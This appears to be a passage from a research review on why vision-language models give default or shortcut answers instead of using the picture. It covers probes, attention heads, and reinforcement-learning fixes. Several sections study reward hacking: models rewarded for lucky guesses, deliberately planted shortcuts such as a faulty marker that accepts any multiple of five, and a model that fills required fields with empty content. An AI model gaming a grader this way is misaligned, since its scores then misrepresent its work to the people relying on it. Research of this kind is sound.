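|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that weak position IDs cause many of the errors. But it also gave the model the right location, which would help a model that had confused two objects and might equally help one that was about to guess. The accuracy scores don't show whether the wrong answers named a neighbouring object's features or the most common features in the grid.

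Assouel and colleagues tested only one model and don't know why shared features weaken the model's position IDs. A follow-up, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), traces the position signals mainly to the vision encoder and secondarily to the language model. Strengthening these signals corrected binding failures in natural images.

### Attention to near matches

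Objects that share features may also interfere because the model represents them in similar ways. Haputhanthri and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of single coloured letters and compared its internal states for each combination of colour and letter. The states were more similar when two objects shared a colour or a letter, as a green T and a green L do. If the model had a separate code for every combination, sharing a feature would make no difference. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared codes for colours and letters, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes. The shared-code pattern also fitted better in LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3.

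The model attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. The researchers measured this in scenes of 50 objects, with one target and about equal numbers of distractors that shared its colour, its shape or neither.

Attention to near matches doesn't prove they cause binding errors. A model that checked both constraints properly might also attend to near matches, because they are the objects most easily mistaken for the target. Another model could attend to them and then give a default answer. The training experiments in the same study are more informative about shortcuts.

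### Answering directly or pointing first

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 search scenes. The direct version received a prompt such as "blue H" and learned to answer only "True" or "False". The pointing version learned to write the coordinates, shape and colour of one object after another, and to answer "True" as soon as it reached the target.

Training scenes contained one target or none. Test scenes used new combinations of colour and letter and contained between 1 and 50 targets. The direct and pointing versions were both almost always right when there was one target, so the new combinations alone were not a problem. With more targets, only the pointing version remained accurate. Extra targets should make the search easier, since finding any one is enough. The direct version must therefore have learned a rule that depended on the statistics of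 the training scenes.

The experiment doesn't identify that rule. The model may have looked for an odd one out, which would work with a single target but fail when all 50 objects were targets. That would be a shortcut but not a frequency default, because it uses the picture. The right answer was "True" whenever there were extra targets, so these scenes can't reveal a bias toward "True", a weakness the counting results don't share.

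For counting, both versions were trained on scenes with up to 10 objects and tested on scenes with 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger numbers, while the pointing version still counted well. This held whether the objects in the test scenes were more or less varied than those in training.

A model would score 0% if it only ever gave numbers that had been answers in training. That would be a frequency default, but the published scores don't show which wrong numbers the model gave. The pointing version had an advantage because its written list numbered the objects, so it could copy the last number.

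Other versions help to show why pointing worked:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Direct answer with a long prompt | The prompt explained the task, but the model still gave only the answer |
| No coordinates | The model listed and numbered the objects but wrote dots in place of coordinates |
| Description first | The model described each object before giving its coordinates |
| Dots only | The model wrote a row of dots and then the answer |
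| Shuffled order | The model pointed at the objects in random order |

None of these did better than the original pointing version. The version without coordinates still numbered the objects, so numbering alone doesn't explain the full benefit. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that writing an object's location just before its description helps the model keep that object's features together.

The two methods also differed in the same direction for LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, and on photographs. On photographs, however, both versions had difficulty even with the numbers of objects they had seen in training.

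### The heads that move the search along

Haputhanthri and colleagues examined whether a model that writes coordinates also attends to the objects one at a time. They studied Molmo-7B, which its developers had trained to point. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention centred on the corresponding object, with the closest match in layer 19.

The researchers then replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, which made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates. The effect was again strongest in layer 19, and they traced it to a small set of attention heads, which they call search heads.

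When these swaps inserted a pattern from an object later in the sequence, the model went on to the object after that one and skipped those in between. When the pattern came from an earlier object, the model didn't start again from there. It seems to follow a fixed order and keep a record of what it has already counted.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B also has search heads. When the researchers stopped the most important ones from attending to the picture, accuracy fell substantially. Blocking randomly chosen heads, or those with the lowest scores in the swap test, had little effect. This is strong evidence that search heads help produce the answer, but it doesn't show what a model does when it answers without searching.

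### Why a readable answer may go unused

If a probe can read the right answer from a model's states, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows the answer. Huang and colleagues used probes to measure how much vision encoders retain about which features belong together. Their measure is the share of uncertainty about the objects that a state removes:

1 − H(objects | state) / H(objects)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If uncertainty about the objects in a scene is 10 bits, and falls to 4 bits once the state is known, the share is 60%. The encoders' single summary token held less than half of the binding information, but the full set of picture tokens held nearly all of it. The encoder's output therefore often contains the information needed to avoid binding errors. A vision-language model may still fail to use it, just as the model in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at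 3D Reasoning?* gave the right colour counts far less often than a probe did.

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, show how misleading a probe can be. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, then replaced each picture with a gray rectangle. With two possible answers to each question, the results were:

| Direction | Probe | Model with picture | Model with gray rectangle |
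|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe did best on "above or below", where removing the picture made almost no difference to the model's accuracy. The model was correct on about 99% of the questions whose answer was "above", but on only about 40% of those whose answer was "below". Unrelated photographs gave nearly the same accuracy as the originals, so the result was not a reaction to a blank picture.

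Liao and colleagues then strengthened the signal that distinguishes "above" from "below" inside the model. Accuracy rose by about 21 points with the original picture and by 19 points with the gray rectangle. An intervention that changes the answer can therefore strengthen a default instead of helping the model use the picture.

A constant preference for "above" can't explain the probe's 94.1%, because it doesn't predict which answer is right for each question. The names of the objects probably help, since a lamp is more likely to be above a table than below it. The states may also contain visual information that the model doesn't use. Running the probe on states from the gray rectangles would help separate these explanations.

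On "in front or behind", the model did worse than chance with the picture and close to chance without it, so it must have used something in the picture in the wrong way. This error is not a default to the most frequent answer, and a probe score alone would not have revealed it. Liao and colleagues found the same broad pattern in all but the weakest of 14 models. These models used the picture for left and right, relied mostly on defaults for above and below, and scored at or below chance on depth.

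Probes can also pick up irrelevant differences. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B was 100% accurate in all 32 layers because the wording was enough to tell the tasks apart. Changing the model's states had the largest effect in layer 5, but the probe's scores could not show this because they were the same in every layer.

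### Knowledge defaults inside the model

Probes are more useful when researchers compare two pictures that differ only in the relevant detail. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs such as a normal ostrich and one with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but in only 6 of the altered ones.

Zhou and colleagues examined errors where the model gave the usual count for an altered picture. In 49.8% of these errors by the 3B model and 62.5% of those by the 7B model, a probe gave the true count a probability above 50% in a middle layer, but the usual count became dominant in later layers. In these cases, the model more likely defaulted to prior knowledge than failed to see the alteration. In the remaining cases, the model may have missed the alteration, or the probe may have failed to find the information.

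The researchers also took the state of the prompt's last token from the run with the altered picture and copied it into the run with the normal picture. Copying it in the middle layers hardly changed the model's preference between the two counts. The effect rose sharply in layer 27 of 36, during the attention step. A larger effect near the end is partly inevitable, because the last token's final state determines the answer, but the sharp rise suggests that much of the relevant information reaches that token only at that point.

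In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) found attention heads that help models answer from general knowledge. They showed five models objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, and asked for either the colour in the picture or the usual colour. Switching off 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the visible colour, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. The models were giving the usual colour because the question asked for it. The same heads may also lead models to answer from general knowledge when they should use the picture, but this experiment doesn't test that.

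### Confidence that rises too early

A model that gives a default answer may favour that answer before it has done any reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this idea in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, but tested it only on text-only mathematics and code questions.

1. Let the model write out its reasoning and answer.
2. Cut the reasoning off after each step and make the model start its answer there.
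3. Record how strongly the probabilities for the next token favour a few options.
4. Plot this confidence over the course of the reasoning and measure the area under the curve.

Confidence is the negative entropy of the probabilities:

confidence = Σ p log p

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, confidence is −0.69. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is −0.06. A model that is confident from the start has a larger area under its curve than one whose confidence grows gradually.

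Zhang and colleagues deliberately created three kinds of shortcut. Some prompts claimed that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was right. In other cases, the models learned during training that the question number revealed the answer, or that the automatic marker accepted any multiple of five. For the professor and question-number hints, a response counted as a shortcut if it was right with the hint but wrong without it. For the faulty marker, a response counted if that marker accepted it but a correct one did not.

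The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen shortcut response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 50% is chance. Across three small language models, the figure was 78% to 95% for mathematics and 64% to 77% for code. GPT-4o, which read the written reasoning and looked for signs of a shortcut, was less accurate overall.

To use this method on visual questions, researchers would need the model's written reasoning, its token probabilities, and examples where they know it took a shortcut, such as pictures altered to make the default answer wrong. Asking the model how confident it is would not be a good substitute. Zhang and colleagues found models' stated confidence unreliable, and *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence often hardly changed when its reasoning did.

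Early confidence is also harder to interpret when there is a picture, because a model may get the right answer from the picture at once. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measured both early confidence and dependence on the picture. To measure dependence, they replaced the picture with a blank one at each step of the reasoning and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

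| Model on CLEVR | Accuracy | Early confidence | Dependence on picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.17% | 0.856 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.71% | 0.772 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 86.67% | 0.224 | 0.59 |

The last two models had similar accuracy and similar dependence on the picture but very different early confidence, so high early confidence doesn't by itself show that a model is guessing. Both measures track only the correct answer, so they can't show when a model first settles on a wrong default. The dependence score can also be too low, because the written reasoning may already describe what the model saw.

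Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, found that in 33.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's multiple-choice errors, the model had settled on its wrong option by the middle of its reasoning. On average, though, the correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began, at 28.5% to 26.8%, and fell behind within its first quarter. A default answer would normally lead from the start, so many of these errors may have arisen during the reasoning.

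Pan and colleagues also replaced the pictures with blank, blurred or unrelated ones while keeping the reasoning fixed. Compared with these replacements, the original picture raised the probability of the correct option by 7.4 points and that of the wrong option by 1.5 points at the end of the reasoning. The picture still pushed the model towards the correct answer, but the written reasoning outweighed it.

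Misperception can look much like a default in these measurements. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models and found that later reasoning usually reinforced an early answer, whether it was right or wrong. A model that misreads a cylinder as a sphere could be confident in "sphere" from the first step without having used a default.

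### Telling a default from a binding error

A frequency default doesn't depend on the picture, so replacing the picture can help distinguish it from a binding error. This test can't distinguish a binding error from a scene-majority default, since both depend on the picture. Attention to near matches, a right answer that can be read from the model's internal features, and early confidence are each compatible with either a default or a binding error.

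Position IDs offer a more direct test. In the earlier scene with ten objects, researchers could read the position ID just before a model gives a wrong answer:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Likely position ID | Effect of moving it to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Scene-majority default | no single object | little or none |
| Binding error | often a near match | answer becomes "cylinder" |
| Dropped constraint | a near match | answer becomes "cylinder" |

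None of the experiments above tested these predictions. Moving the position ID might also make a model look up an object's features when it would otherwise have guessed, so a corrected answer would be weaker evidence than an unchanged one.

To tell a binding error from a dropped constraint, researchers would also need to know how the model represents the object's colour. Suppose the model answers "sphere" and its position ID points to object 3, the small green metal sphere. If its states represent that object as red, it has probably made a binding error by combining features from different objects. If they represent it as green, it has probably ignored the colour in the question. A probe could suggest which explanation is right, but researchers would then have to change the colour in the model's states and see whether the answer changes.

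## Training experiments that create or reduce default answers

Measurements inside a model can suggest why it gave a default answer, while training experiments can show what makes default answers more or less common. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score usually depends on the final answer, and *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) points out that this also rewards correct guesses.

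### What a reward for the right answer pays for

Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing. A model that always gives a default answer that is right half the time earns about 500 points on 1,000 questions without looking at the pictures. Another model tries to check four constraints per question, applies each correctly 80% of the time, and gets the answer wrong if it misapplies any of them. It earns about 410 points (0.8⁴ × 1,000). Guessing earns more reward until the model applies each constraint correctly about 84% of the time.

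Many of the experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, often eight, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are right, GRPO gives each right one an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, which makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't reward the parts that led to the right answer more than the rest. *ASTERISM* makes this point about questions with several images, where an answer read from one image gets the same reward as one that combines them.

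If all eight responses are right, every advantage is zero, even if seven of them were guesses. A question whose default answer is wrong can reinforce checking, but only if at least one response in the group reaches the right answer by checking.

### Learning without pictures

A model can also improve at visual questions without seeing pictures during training. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry questions with GRPO and varied what accompanied each question. Before this training, the model scored 17.5% with pictures.

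| Shown during training | Gain when tested with pictures | Gain when tested without |
|---|---|---|
| Real picture | 23.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Text description of the picture | 17.1 points | 3.7 points |
| No picture | 13.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Gray rectangle | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |

Training with gray rectangles in place of real pictures produced 52% of the gain from real pictures, and 78% in a larger, seven-billion-parameter model. These gains mostly disappeared when the test pictures were missing, so the models hadn't just learned to guess from the text. They may have become better at geometry, which helped when they had a picture. A higher score after training on pictures is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to use them.

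Longer training with real pictures made the model worse at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate, although its geometry accuracy had risen to about 44% after 400 steps. Ye and colleagues tested this skill with pairs of plots that had the same question but different answers. The model got both plots right in 45.5% of pairs before training and about 41% after those 400 steps.

### Describing the picture first

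In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 3B model on about 273,000 questions and found that plain GRPO often led to short, empty reasoning. They concluded that the model was ignoring the picture and answering from patterns in the question's text. In one example, a plot showed the number of boxes in each shipment, and the question was how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes. The model wrote that it needed to look for 56 in the plot, then answered "1", although the right answer was zero. They based their conclusion on responses like this one, not on a test without pictures.

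The remedy was to make the model describe the picture before reasoning. The language part of the model then tried to answer the question from the description alone, and a right answer earned a small extra reward. On the shipment question, a model trained this way listed all eleven numbers in the plot and correctly answered "0".

| Benchmark | Original model | Plain GRPO | Visionary-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
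| MathVista | 61.5% | 61.8% | 69.4% |
| MathVision | 19.1% | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| MMStar | 52.4% | 54.3% | 66.5% |
| MMBench | 82.1% | 78.6% | 84.1% |

In smaller training runs, requiring a description accounted for more than half of the improvement over plain GRPO, and the extra reward accounted for the rest. The requirement could also lead to a new shortcut. When Xia and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model put brief reasoning where the description belonged and left the reasoning section empty.

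The gains did not appear in an outside test. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Visionary-R1 averaged 33.9% on seven benchmarks, compared with 35.5% for the untrained model. Only one of the seven, MathVision, was among the original four, and both models scored 40.4% on it. The two teams' MathVision scores differ so much that the teams must have tested or marked the models differently. Li and colleagues were also comparing Visionary-R1 with their own method.

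That method uses a similar reward for descriptions. They counted a response as a shortcut if the final answer was right but another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, couldn't get the answer from the description. They report that the extra reward lowered the average shortcut rate from 10.4% to 9.4% in a 3B model and from 10.1% to 9.8% in a 7B model. However, a simple average of their results for the seven benchmarks shows a drop from 9.1% to 8.4% for the 3B model and 8.7% with or without the reward for the 7B model. The measure is also imperfect, because a model can use a detail in the picture without writing it down.

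Neither team tested its model with answer frequencies that differed from those in training, or on combinations of familiar features that were left out of training. The improvements could therefore come partly from new default answers that suit the benchmarks.

### Tying each step to a place in the picture

In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025), each step of the model's reasoning includes the coordinates of a point in the picture. A larger model wrote about 30,000 examples, including some in which it noticed a mistake and went back. Sarch and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on these examples and then with GRPO. The reward required a right answer and valid coordinates, but the coordinates didn't have to match the object described. People judged 72.8% of the points accurate.

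| Test of spatial reasoning | Original model | Plain GRPO | With coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-2 | 46.1% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| BLINK | 44.4% | 46.5% | 48.5% |
| RoboSpatial | 54.4% | 69.7% | 67.1% |

Only the difference on SAT-2, which also supplied the training questions, is clearly larger than the margin of error. A version trained on similar examples without coordinates scored 58.7% on SAT-2, so the examples account for about nine points of the thirteen-point difference and the coordinates for about four. On BLINK, the coordinates added three points.

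The coordinates did change how the model searched. On 300 SAT-2 questions, its reasoning covered an average of 3.5 regions of the picture, compared with 1.8 after plain GRPO and 1.7 after training without coordinates. Writing down locations may help a model keep track of objects, like printing numbers on shapes in the counting tests and pointing before answering in the search experiments.

BLINK and RoboSpatial contain new kinds of scenes, so they are a better test than SAT-2 of whether the method works beyond its training data. They don't test new answer frequencies or new combinations of known features.

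### Penalising answers that ignore the order of events

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) follows a shortcut as it develops in Qwen3-VL-8B, which Xu trained with a GRPO-style method to answer questions about videos. At many points during training, Xu gave the model 640 other multiple-choice questions about the order of events, first with the normal video and then with its frames shuffled. The score is the share of answers that stayed the same, so a high score suggests that the model doesn't use the order of events. With five options, random answers would score about 20%.

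When the reward depended almost entirely on correct answers, the score stayed between 75% and 78% for the first 16 steps, then rose to about 91% within roughly a dozen more. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve.

Xu next subtracted a penalty whenever the model's answer was right but didn't change after shuffling:

reward = 0.9 × right answer + 0.1 × correct format − λ × (right and unchanged)

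Each term written in words is 1 if true and 0 if false, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last column below is accuracy minus the share of answers that were right and unchanged.

| λ | Unchanged answers | Accuracy | Right and unchanged | Right, but changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

The model kept its answer less often as the penalty increased. Xu interprets the lower accuracy as the loss of points that the model had earned through the shortcut. Another possible explanation is that the model could earn more by giving wrong answers to questions that it could have answered from individual frames. Under the formula with λ = 1, a right answer that doesn't change earns nothing, while a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.1.

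The penalty partly reversed the shortcut. With λ = 1 from the start, the score rose to about 89% before falling to 67%. Xu also took the model trained without a penalty and added the same penalty for 50 more steps. The score fell to 60% when he did this before the sudden rise, but stayed between 78% and 88% when he did it after the shortcut was established. Longer training might have lowered the score further, as it did in the run with the penalty from the start.

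Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model that keeps its answer may have recognised an object or action that made one option likely, rather than guessed from the question. The penalty also uses the same kind of shuffling as the test, so a model could lower its score by learning to answer differently whenever frames look out of order. Some methods similarly exploited VQA-CP by avoiding common answers. Testing with a different kind of change, such as replacing one event with another, would show whether the model had learned to follow events. Xu used new questions from a different source, but didn't vary the answer frequencies or test new combinations of known events.

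### Asking sub-questions

A model can break the question into parts instead of describing the whole picture. Amjith trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write and answer its own sub-questions before giving a final answer. A response earned +1 if it included at least one answered sub-question and its final answer was right, and −1 otherwise.

On 500 questions about photographs from A-OKVQA, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 52.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 51.6%, so the sub-questions added the equivalent of three correct answers. Compared with the untrained model, results improved by 50% on counting and 33% on identifying materials, but fell by 37.5% on colours and 13.3% on spatial relations. These categories were probably small, so a change of 37.5% could mean three questions out of eight.

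Sub-questions hurt accuracy more on CLEVR. After training on photographs, the self-questioning model scored 97.6% on CLEVR when asked for a direct answer, about the same as before training, but only 81.0% when asked to write sub-questions first. The extra steps introduced mistakes on questions it could otherwise answer. Training on CLEVR itself reduced the gap to 1.4 points.

The reward didn't require useful sub-questions, and on CLEVR the model often just reworded the original question. A reward that also checked an intermediate answer for each constraint could discourage skipping constraints, and CLEVR's lists of objects would make that check possible.

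Amjith did test the method on a different kind of picture. The small gain on photographs after training on CLEVR, mentioned earlier, came from the model that generated sub-questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on CLEVR gave 12 fewer right answers out of 500. Amjith didn't use CLEVR's colour-swap test, CoGenT, which would have tested new combinations directly.

### Training with near matches as wrong answers

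Another approach is to train a model to reject hard negatives, which are answers that are almost right. Ranjith Chodavarapu tested this in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* with CompHall, a set of 2,860 questions about photographs. Each question has a right answer and two wrong ones, one closer to correct than the other. If a person is to the right of a car, for example, the closer wrong answer is "left of" and the other is "above". For a question about an object's colour, the closer wrong answer is usually the colour of another object in the picture.

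Training raised the probability of the right answer and rewarded the model for ranking it above the two wrong ones. The table shows accuracy before and after training. The column for CV-Bench, a separate benchmark, gives accuracy on two-option questions about spatial relations, averaged over both orders of the options.

| Model | CompHall with picture | CompHall without picture | CV-Bench spatial relations |
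|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5% → 51.1% | 39.2% → 44.6% | 57.6% → 60.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.0% → 59.8% | 39.0% → 42.6% | 62.8% → 85.9% |
| Idefics2-8B | 52.2% → 52.6% | 45.9% → 48.8% | 63.8% → 69.8% |

Training improved LLaVA-1.5 more when it was tested without the picture than with it. On CompHall's spatial questions, the picture added 8.8 points to its accuracy before training but nothing afterwards. The model seems to have learned mainly which answers fit the wording of the questions. LLaVA-NeXT, however, learned to use the picture better for spatial questions, and that improvement carried over to CV-Bench.

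There is little sign that training improved binding. On the colour questions, which test binding most directly, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy stayed at 79.0% and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 73.3% to 72.4%. Including the wrong answers in training made no measurable difference. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% on CompHall when trained only on the right answers and 51.5% with the full method in a matched run.

Chodavarapu's study went further than most of the others in testing new cases. He trained the LLaVA models only on questions whose right answer was "left" or "right", then tested them on "above" and "below". On CV-Bench, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on the new words rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all four directions. On CompHall, the same model did not improve on the new words, possibly because they had appeared in training only as wrong answers and the model learned to reject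 them. Rejecting them wouldn't hurt accuracy on CV-Bench, where both options are new words.

Training also created some new default answers. After training on all of CompHall's question types, or on all but the spatial ones, LLaVA-1.5 said that at least 92% of a set of statements about spatial relations were true, although only about half were. It also became more likely to say that absent objects were present.

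### Combining skills learned separately

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-VL models on two separate tasks with coloured shapes. One was to add up the areas of all the shapes in a picture, and the other was to find the shape closest to a given one. They then tested the models on a new combination of the two skills by asking for the total area of a given shape and its closest neighbour.

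| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 13.0% |
| Supervised, with worked solutions | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| GRPO | 17.4% | 31.2% |
| GRPO with descriptions and rewards for intermediate steps | 28.6% | 52.8% |

After GRPO, the 7B model scored 74.6% on areas and 83.2% on finding the closest shape. If combining these skills added no difficulty and errors on the two tasks were independent, it would have scored about 62% on the combined questions, twice its actual score. When Li and colleagues trained and tested the models with written descriptions instead of pictures, scores on the combined task after GRPO reached 93.0% and 81.2%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from working with pictures.

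Describing the picture first raised the 7B model's accuracy on areas from 74.6% to 87.4% but lowered its accuracy on the combined task from 31.2% to 28.0%. Rewards for intermediate results, such as the right area for one shape, credit correct steps even when the final answer is wrong. They raised accuracy on the combined task to 39.6%, and using them together with the descriptions gave the 52.8% in the table.

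Li and colleagues also changed the goal of each task. When they asked for the largest area instead of the total, the models trained with supervision scored below 2%, while those trained with GRPO scored about 95%. The supervised models may have kept adding up the areas as they had in training, which would be a default procedure rather than a default answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) similarly concludes that models trained with reinforcement learning are less likely than supervised models to copy combinations that were common in training.

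This tests new combinations of skills, not of attributes such as colour and shape. It also doesn't vary how often each answer occurs, but the answers are areas, so guessing a single common number would rarely be right.

### Making the picture necessary

Even without a special reward, reinforcement learning can also teach a model to search a picture if the questions can't be answered another way. Ye and colleagues showed this with plots of labelled points and questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it. The plots come in pairs. In one pair, the lowest point is at (−1, −1) in one plot and (6, −1) in the other, so the same question has different answers.

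Without a picture, a 7B model could guess the answers to only 0.3% of these questions. Ye and colleagues trained it with plain GRPO on plots with 8 or 12 points, and its accuracy on plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training with gray rectangles in place of the plots gave essentially no improvement, unlike in the geometry experiment.

In a follow-up experiment, each training plot came with a written description that gave away the answer. The plots, questions and reward stayed the same, but the average gain after 30 steps fell from 32.3 to 12.0 points. The model earned nearly full reward in training because it could read the answers from the text.

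Mixing ordinary questions into the training data preserved most of the improvement on plots. When a third of the questions were about plots and the rest were ordinary, the model's accuracy on 20-point plots rose by 27.5 percentage points, compared with 33.0 from training on plots alone. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 51%, whereas training on plots alone lowered it to 41.9%.

The trained model also got better at finding named points, a task it hadn't practised, including in a separate set of plots that predated the training data. Ye and colleagues didn't change the answer frequencies between training and test, but a model that defaulted to the most frequent answers would score almost nothing on these questions.

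Each question gives only one condition, such as being the lowest point, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of training would teach a model to check several constraints. One could adapt the ten-object scene for that purpose by pairing it with a version that swaps the shapes of the target and a near match. A model that always gave the most common shape would then be wrong about both pictures.
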